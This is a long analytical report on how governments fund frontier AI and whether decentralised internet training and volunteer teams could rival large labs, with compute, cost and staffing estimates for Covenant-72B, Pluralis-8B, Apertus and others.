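A grant pays researchers for work they have proposed. They usually publish the results and keep whatever they build. The government gets new knowledge and trained people, but no shares and little say once the work has started. The US National Science Foundation's $75 million for AI2's open science models is one such grant.

The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is more closely tied to the government's own work. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for shared data, software and scientific models. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to work with its laboratories. The programme aims to speed up research in areas such as fusion and materials, so the department can use the companies' general-purpose models without having to train a competing one.

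### Public computers

A government can also buy a supercomputer and give researchers time on it. It decides who may use the machine, but has to replace it when it ages. Britain's £750 million AI Research Resource serves universities and public bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models. One of its machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. At the end of that year, Anthropic was using about 220 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI provides.

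Switzerland trained its language model Apertus on a public computer, Alps. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the total was about

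6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

GPT-6 Astra took about 150 times as many. The final run for Apertus would have cost around $14 million by the method Denain and Wu used for the Chinese companies. That money, plus spending on salaries and experiments, paid for a model that anyone can inspect and a team in Switzerland that knows how to train one. Apertus is not a frontier model, and the team was not trying to build one.

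The European Union is planning a much larger project of up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Its €20 billion fund is meant to cover about a third of the capital cost, so the total would be around €60 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy a little under two gigawatts of data centres. One developer with all of this capacity could probably train a very good model. But the sites would serve many companies and researchers, and private investors will want paying customers for their share of the machines.

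### Purchase contracts

In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the full $200 million is about what Anthropic's customers paid it every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to US federal agencies in 2025 for $1 a year, which suggests they valued the government more as a reference for other customers than as a source of income.

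Britain uses some contracts to pay for development. Sovereign AI, a government unit that supports British AI companies, runs a £180 million procurement programme in which a public body describes a problem and a small company builds and tests a solution. The company keeps the intellectual property. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two awards:

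- Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the systems underneath.
- Doubleword gets £2 million to run open-weight models on British computers for the government. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

Both contracts depend on someone else to train the models. Arondite's software would make the armed forces less dependent on any single developer, at a much lower cost than building a national model.

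### Advance purchase commitments

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that is not yet on the market. The developer can show the promise to investors, who then know there will be at least one customer. Donors used a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind to encourage companies to make pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. If the buyer pays only for a product that meets its standard, the developer bears most of the cost of failure.

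Britain is trying this with AI chips. In December 2026 it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). The hardware will go into the AI Research Resource, so the state also gets computers it would have had to buy anyway.

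The chips may turn out worse than Nvidia's, leaving researchers with slower machines. Japan's Fifth Generation project had this problem when ordinary workstations overtook its specialized computers. But the British commitment is small, and three companies with different designs are less likely to all fail than a single company is to fail.

### Share purchases

A government that buys shares gets part of the company's future value and sometimes voting rights. Britain has also bought shares in Fractile. The Sovereign AI venture fund and the state-owned British Business Bank joined private investors such as CapitalG in a funding round of more than £500 million in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion. The government is now a shareholder and one of the company's first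 customers, so it has a financial reason to judge the chips leniently.

China buys shares on a larger scale. In January 2025, Verdict reported that two state-backed investors had set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion. That March, officials announced a national venture capital fund that they hoped would attract about $138 billion over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies (Nover, *China announces a state-backed AI fund*). Cities have their own funds too.

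The national AI fund's best-documented investment is its stake in Kling AI, which makes video generators. Kling's parent company, Kuaishou, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that the fund would pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the business, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). The fund also gets redemption rights, which usually let an investor sell its shares back if something goes wrong, such as the company failing to list on a stock exchange. These rights make the investment a little more like a loan.

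The evidence about Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is nearly as good. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* reports that the national AI fund was said to be among the lead investors in a $3.5 billion round. The round valued Moonshot at $35 billion, so the investors in it together bought about 10% of the company. China Daily had reported in May 2026 that a Beijing AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile had become shareholders.

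Some public money reaches Moonshot less directly. A Shenzhen investment fund owns 11.76% of the company. China's national social security fund supplied 29.37% of that fund's money and a Shenzhen city company supplied 22.03%, according to a China Times (华夏时报) post republished on Sina (2026). The two public bodies therefore have a combined indirect interest of about 6% in Moonshot, though the investment fund's manager would normally cast the votes.

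### Who bought into DeepSeek

DeepSeek's funding is harder to establish because the company has never announced the details. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the Chinese government, with the state's main chip fund as lead investor. A month later, Reuters named the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors in a round of about 50 billion yuan.

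The first public evidence of the price came from Anhui Korrun, a luggage company. It disclosed that a fund in which it had a small share had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). This implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company (the $67 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars). The filing confirms that the round took place, but does not show that the chip fund took part.

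State money in the second round is much better documented. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company registration records from November 2026 that list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money, which would be about 8.1 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) if the round raised the reported 105.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

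The investors in that round together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, including about 1.3% held by China Mobile. Tencent and the CATL funds each invested more than China Mobile did. Yicai Global does not name the national AI fund among the investors, so reports that the fund bought shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot are better supported for Moonshot. State-owned companies may also have commercial reasons to invest. China Mobile, for example, sells cloud computing and needs good models to offer its customers.

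### The Gulf states

Sovereign funds invest a state's savings, and those of the Gulf states are large enough to be significant funders of frontier AI. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which manages about $900 billion, owns the AI company Humain. The fund could pay an annual compute bill as large as Anthropic's with roughly 4% of its assets.

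Abu Dhabi has also funded its own models. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which was among the best open-weight models at the time. Most of the institute's later models have been much smaller. The emirate has since put far more money into foreign companies and into data centres at home, including a planned one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. These investments give it income and a place in the industry without requiring it to build a frontier team, but it still needs American permission to import the best chips.

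### The proposed US stakes

The US government has recently begun to ask for shares in return for money it might once have given away. In May 2026 it agreed to grant $2.013 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers, and to receive shares in each. Its stake in GlobalFoundries is reportedly 1%.

Under one proposal, the US government would get stakes in AI companies without paying for them. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund. OpenAI had already published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay its returns to American households.

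President Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was considering public stakes in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Anthropic was not taking part. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reports that the announcement surprised some of the companies. Trump also said that his ideas and Bernie Sanders's "aren't that far apart" on the economics. Sanders wanted public ownership of half of each company.

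In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). If all of them had to give the same percentage, OpenAI would not be at a disadvantage.

At the valuations of the time, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion and 5% of Anthropic $48.25 billion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Trump said that owning part of the industry would make Americans rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Divided among the roughly 134 million US households, the two stakes would come to about $680 each. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each household would get about $27 annually. Stakes in Google and Meta would add to this, and the shares could rise a great deal, but 5% is a modest gift compared with the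 disruption that the proposal's supporters expect from AI.

In July 2026 the talks were still at an early stage, and the plan was thought likely to need an act of Congress. Stan (2026) had pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed. By early December the proposals had not become policy. Congress had passed no such law, and no leading AI company was known to have handed over shares.

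The nearest thing to a public dividend was a planned donation from an individual. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that one of Anthropic's founders planned to give a large sum to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). The White House announced in *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) that the programme held more than $9 billion by the start of December. A donation to the programme would give the government no shares or votes in Anthropic.

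### Cheap land, power and credit

Governments can also make data centres cheaper or faster to build. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. Companies would pay for the buildings, and the department would get rent and perhaps some computing power nearby. The Financial Times reported that year that some Chinese provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The discounts give China's chip makers customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

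Cheaper electricity reduces the cost of a data centre only slightly. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year at $60 per megawatt-hour would spend about $530 million on power. Its $38 billion construction cost, spread over six years, adds $6.3 billion a year. Halving the price of electricity would therefore cut the yearly total by about 4%. A developer with customers waiting could easily gain more from getting a grid connection a year earlier.

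Cheap credit can help an AI developer as much as cheap power. On Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip loan, each percentage point of interest costs $345 million in the first year. A government could lower the rate by guaranteeing the debt, as Broadcom did, but taxpayers would then owe billions if the developer failed. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee in November 2025 and withdrew the idea within a day, after a public outcry. The federal government has been more willing to lend for power stations. That month the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

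### Does any state sponsor a frontier model of its own?

No government is known to be paying for its own frontier model. Most of the sums in the table are totals for several years. The last column compares them with one year of Anthropic's compute spending, about $39 billion at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The conversions assume $1.33 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Public spending | Amount | Share of Anthropic's yearly compute bill |
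|---|---|---|
| US science grant to AI2, over five years | $75 million | 0.2% |
| Britain's advance purchase of chips | £146.8 million ($195 million) | 0.5% |
| US defence contract with one AI company, maximum | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Britain's AI procurement programme | £180 million ($240 million) | 0.6% |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | £750 million ($1 billion) | 2.5% |
| China Mobile's investment in DeepSeek, estimated | 8.1 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) | 3% |
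| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | 21% |
| EU fund for gigafactories | €20 billion ($23 billion) | 58% |

Only the last two amounts are large enough to pay for a serious attempt at the frontier, and both will be divided among many recipients. Switzerland directs its own model but spends far too little to compete with the leading companies. China comes closest in another way, because public bodies and state-owned companies now own parts of DeepSeek and Moonshot. They sponsor those companies by supplying money, as do many private investors.

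A secret government project is possible, but its cost would be hard to hide. The United States spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence, and a compute bill like Anthropic's would take more than a third of that. The project would also need as much electricity as a city and hundreds of thousands of chips, which come from a handful of suppliers with long waiting lists. A government could more easily hide a smaller project that adapted a company's existing model for military or intelligence work.

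## Can computers pooled over the internet replace a data centre?

Open collectives needed someone else's data centre or supercomputer for every large model they trained. Decentralised training might free them from this. It means training one model on computers in many places, joined by ordinary internet links. A few start-ups have shown that it works, but their largest runs are still about two thousand times smaller than the largest known run by a company.

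### Why the machines normally sit side by side

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and make those changes. When many machines share a batch, they have to combine their changes before the next step. Each machine has one change for every parameter, so each exchange is as large as the model.

Data centres have links fast enough for this, but homes do not. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits a second. Each change takes 32 bits and has to travel both ways:

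2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The model needed about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges would take 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are another problem, because one failure can stop the whole training run. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (cited in Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Meta could swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy. In a volunteer network, someone may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make almost no progress.

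### Exchanging changes less often

One solution is to let each participant train alone for a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. A round goes as follows:

1. All participants start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on different data for many steps.
3. Each subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives a single combined change.
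4. The participants share these changes, average them and apply the average to the copy they started with.

DiLoCo's developers could run up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants divided the changes into groups of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each group. Each change they sent took 2 bits for its rough size and 12 bits for its position. This reduced a group of 32-bit changes from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of about 146. Participants recorded what they left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes that were repeatedly in the same direction were eventually sent.

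For a model with 72 billion parameters, compression cuts each participant's upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2. When participants exchanged updates every 30 training steps, a round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time.

The method gets less efficient as more participants join. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. Every participant also needs enough memory to hold the whole model, which rules out nearly all home computers.

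### Covenant-72B

The largest run of this kind with published results is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI began in September 2025 and described in March 2026. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Templar, the company's training project, had planned to use at least 1.2 trillion.

Anyone could join without asking permission, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the price of a rack with 72 similar chips at $3 million, so eight would cost about $330,000. The participants were small data-centre operators or people who could rent from one, hardly volunteers in the usual sense. At least 70 took part over the whole run, but the system used contributions from at most 20 in any round and 17 on average, or roughly 135 chips at a time.

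Participants earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. This gave them a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's changes and collecting the reward. A program called a validator therefore scored the submissions:

- It applied a participant's change to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text.
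- It compared the improvement on the data it had assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. Someone who had really done the work should do better on the assigned data, and a participant who did worse got a negative score.
- It scaled the changes to a similar size, so that one faulty or malicious participant could not swamp the rest.

Checking every participant's changes would have taken too much computing, so the validator tested only some participants each round and kept a running ranking. On average, 24 participants submitted changes and the system used those from 17. Lidin and colleagues do not report a test against a determined group of attackers.

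The table compares the model with two trained in data centres, K2 and Meta's Llama 2. Scores are percentages of correct answers. The last three rows are for versions trained further as chatbots.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Academic and professional questions (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
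| Hard school science (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Primary-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |

These are respectable results for a model trained over the internet. Two earlier decentralised models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, scored 32.7% and 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. But the comparison with Llama 2 can't show how much training over the internet reduced the model's quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and better training data became available after that. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

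The payment system turned out to be fragile. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, which it accused of "decentralization theatre", and the network's token fell by 15%, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). The fall cut the value of what contributors earned. Unchained reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control and cutting off the token payments that were the team's income.

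### Giving each participant one part of the model

The other solution is to split the model, so that each participant needs only enough memory for one part. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a developer can group these into stages and put each stage on a different computer. Each computer processes a piece of text through its stage and sends the results to a computer that holds the next one. After the last stage, the calculation runs backwards through the same computers to work out how each should change its parameters.

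The start-up Pluralis, which raised $7.6 million (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*), used this approach for Pluralis-8B. The main obstacle was the amount of data passed between stages. One piece of text produced 4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits, or 671 million bits, which would take more than three seconds to send over a link of 200 million bits a second. Pluralis cut this traffic a hundredfold by building the model so that about 51 numbers per token carried everything the next stage needed.

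Several computers held copies of each stage and trained them separately. To keep the copies from diverging, the computers averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, choosing a different 5% each time, so every parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Training continued during the averaging.

This approach should get easier as models grow. If a developer doubles the width of the model (the number of values it uses for each token), the traffic between stages doubles but the computation within each stage quadruples. Each calculation then needs less bandwidth, so the computers spend a larger share of their time calculating.

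Pluralis calls its approach "Protocol Learning" and envisages a network that charges people to use the model and shares the income with contributors. This could work because a contributor who holds one stage cannot take the whole model. Pluralis argues that someone with only a credible idea could then attract enough compute to train at frontier scale, and that both they and the contributors could make money. This arrangement would pay contributors, which volunteer projects usually cannot do, but it would make the model less open.

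### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained the model over 40 days in May and June 2026 and published its account in July. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. The 330 machines came from 176 operators. More than half had Nvidia gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had workstation or small data-centre cards. Contributors also needed 80 gigabytes of memory and a fast connection, so they could not use an ordinary laptop.

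The run kept going while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time. People at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and only 208 got in, typically after waiting about six hours. At this small scale, more people were willing to contribute than the system could use.

Avraham and colleagues do not mention any payment to contributors, who got a score and a place in a public ranking. Pluralis dealt with cheating mainly by checking each machine's hardware, and whether its software was unmodified, before letting it join. Admitted machines received a digital credential that Pluralis could decline to renew. Only Pluralis' own machines averaged the parameters. Covenant AI's system judged people's work, while Pluralis relied more on controlling who took part and what software they ran.

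Pluralis also supplied much of the compute. It ran all of the first and last stages, which had 30% of the pooled processing power, and four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total. It also had a copy of every stage, so it could have put the whole model together by itself. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in this respect and say they aim to do without central control.

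They compared the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with that of a similar model trained on a dedicated cluster. The cluster's model did slightly better over the shorter period they trained it. Both models used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from compression. They published no benchmark comparison with centrally trained models.

For each unit of processing power, the network trained 63% as fast as a data centre would have. It handled about 170,000 tokens a second, which about 25 H100 chips in a data centre could have matched. Renting those chips for 40 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $50,000. The run was a technical achievement, but renting chips would have been a much easier way to get the model.

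### The distance from the frontier

The formula used for Apertus, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives:

- **Covenant-72B:** 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23
- **Pluralis-8B:** 6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22

Pluralis measured a slightly higher figure, 3.1 × 10^22. The table compares both runs with GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26, and two open models that did not rely on computers pooled over the internet.

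| Model | Source of compute | Calculations | GPT-6 Astra used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis and contributors, over the internet | 2.6 × 10^22 | 36,000 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | Paid participants, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2,000 times as many |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model (planned total) | Gift from a foundation | 2.5 × 10^24 | 380 times as many |
| Apertus | Swiss public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10^24 | 150 times as many |

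Marin is an open research project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori had donated the compute. This single donor gave about five times as much training compute as Covenant AI's whole network supplied, according to an estimate that counts only the 23 billion parameters the model uses for each token.

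### Will decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold. On those trends the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, so the time to close it is:

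years = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would take 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI's answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take ten years, and if they grew fivefold a year, they would never catch up.

The gap does not seem to have shrunk in 2026. Epoch AI had put the largest decentralised runs at up to 6 × 10^23 calculations, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. The next run that Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists was a systems test in September, with 13 billion parameters and 62.4 billion tokens, and it was a smaller run than Pluralis-8B. Meanwhile the largest known frontier run nearly doubled, from Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 to 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra. On the trend, the gap should have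 fallen to about 250-fold by now, but one year is too short to disprove a trend, particularly when a single large run could restore it.

Fast growth is also easier from a tiny base. To catch up in five years at 20-fold a year, decentralised runs would have to become 20^5, or 3.2 million, times larger. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how much room there is:

- **Folding@home** could have performed about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days at its peak speed. That is about 2% of what GPT-6 Astra took.
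- **Bitcoin's** computers and sites cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could perform 3 × 10^27 calculations in a training run, about three times GPT-6 Astra's total.

From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold and that the current growth could last three to six years. The second estimate looks too long, because at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. They would reach their limit well before they caught up with frontier runs, and Epoch AI also expects them not to catch up this decade.

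Pooled networks could grow, because many AI chips are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half of all AI compute. But many of the other chips already have paying users. If a network is 63% as efficient as a data centre and pays the same price for processing power, training on it costs about 1.6 times as much as in the data centre. The network saves money only if owners accept less than the market price, which they might do if their machines would otherwise sit idle or if they believe in the project.

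### Work that is easier to pool

Computers can share some later stages of training much more easily. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to favour what worked. Separate computers can make the attempts without waiting for one another, even if their copies of the model are slightly out of date.

Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes training a model to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. Fourteen Apple computers in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated the model's practice attempts, and a single B200 chip elsewhere did the training. The model's success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. The start-up Prime Intellect had already done something similar on a larger scale with INTELLECT-2.

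This suits volunteers better than training a model from scratch, and reinforcement learning has become an important way to make models more capable. But both projects, like AI2's Tülu 3, started from a model that a company had already trained.

### Companies can link their own data centres

Large companies can use the same ideas, and they have much better network connections. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft is planning a network of large sites in different regions. RAND's proposal to pool Europe's data centres would use related methods.

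In its study of linked data centres, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a power station with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated optical fibre would join the sites and carry 6 million billion bits a second, 100 million times the home upload speed in the DeepSeek example. At that speed, the sites could exchange changes after every step without the shortcuts that lower quality, and a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

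The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites, which are simpler to run, and to spread out when they can't get enough electricity in one place. Companies can also adopt any compression method volunteers invent, which would reduce the amount of fibre they need.

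## Can volunteers or small teams replace large paid ones?

A network of pooled computers still needs people to write the software, choose the data and keep the training run going. Volunteers or a few specialists with good tools might do that work. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired thousands of employees, though many do jobs that a project without customers could skip.

### Who works at a frontier builder

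Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites the company's registration filing. OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the roughly one year that Calvin French-Owen worked there as an engineer, he wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025).

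DeepSeek is much smaller. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found about 200 authors on its five main papers. That count leaves out any staff who did not write papers.

| Builder | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 |
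| Anthropic | September 2026 | About 5,300 |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | More than 3,000 |
| DeepSeek | Papers up to January 2025 | About 200 authors |
| EleutherAI | November 2026 | 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers |

OpenAI had about 375 people when it built GPT-4, the best model of its time, which it released in March 2023. Much of the hiring since then has been for selling and running the models. A frontier team therefore needs hundreds of people, but perhaps not thousands.

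OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the work done by a large paid team. In the main phase of training, people worked on data, the software that connects the chips, hardware checks and "training run babysitting". Others worked on images, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment.

### What they earn

Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month. This average overstates salaries because $1.1 billion of the total was stock, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. Without the stock, the average is about $38,000 a month, including benefits and payroll taxes.

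Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At DeepSeek they earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month and receive 14 months' pay a year, which comes to about $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The American salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

A few well-known researchers received far larger offers in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that such terms were for a small number of senior roles and were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, got about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. Kabir mentions a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for more than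 $1 billion and left within about a year. Such packages are usually spread over several years, so someone who leaves early probably gets much less than the reported amount.

Spending this kind of money on recruits did help Meta catch up. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. That was about one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before. But pay was only part of the cost, because Meta also gave its recruits computing power equivalent to about a million H100 chips.

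Most of a frontier AI company's expenses would remain if its staff were volunteers. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter. If every employee had worked for nothing, those expenses would have fallen by about a tenth. The cash saving would have been only about $600 million, which the company spent on compute every five and a half days. Unpaid labour would have saved OpenAI a much larger share of its spending in 2016, when pay made up 59% of the total.

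### Why builders want people full-time

Frontier work often needs many people to finish their parts at the same time. French-Owen says about eight engineers, four researchers and a few others built OpenAI's coding agent Codex in seven weeks, working late most nights and through weekends. The team was small, but its members could not have done this after working another job all day. BigScience also had trouble with deadlines and relied on Hugging Face's paid staff to meet them.

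Somebody also has to repair a training run when it fails, at any hour. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips over two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in Meta's much larger run for Llama 3, only three of the 419 interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. Round-the-clock repair is therefore a weaker reason for a large staff than it used to be, although paid engineers wrote that software and a volunteer group would need something equally good.

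Know-how is harder to assess from outside. Companies keep their methods secret, and knowing about a failed experiment can be as useful as knowing about a successful one. But even if nobody had left Anthropic, more than four-fifths of its employees in September 2026 would have joined within the previous 21 months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median tenure at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If newcomers can become useful that quickly, the secrets must be fairly easy to teach inside the company, though a small core of long-serving researchers may still matter a lot.

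Employment also gives researchers access to the chips they need to test their ideas, which is a strong reason for talented people to take a job, whatever the salary. French-Owen wrote that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was tiny compared with the cost of chips. One minor feature of Codex cost as much in chips as the entire infrastructure of Segment, the data company he had co-founded.

The formula that Tadepalli uses for software progress, with an exponent of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for compute, gives a rough idea of how far enthusiasm can make up for missing chips. A team with a tenth of a rival's compute would need

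10^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 6.6

times as much research labour to improve its methods equally fast. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about 43 times as much. Volunteers could conceivably manage the first figure for a while. The second would require a research community larger than any open project has had, and everyone in it would be waiting for a turn on the machines.

### What Linux shows about unpaid work

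Companies pay for most of the work on Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, even though it is the usual example of volunteers outdoing companies. Linus Torvalds started it as a student in 1991, and anyone can still send in a change.

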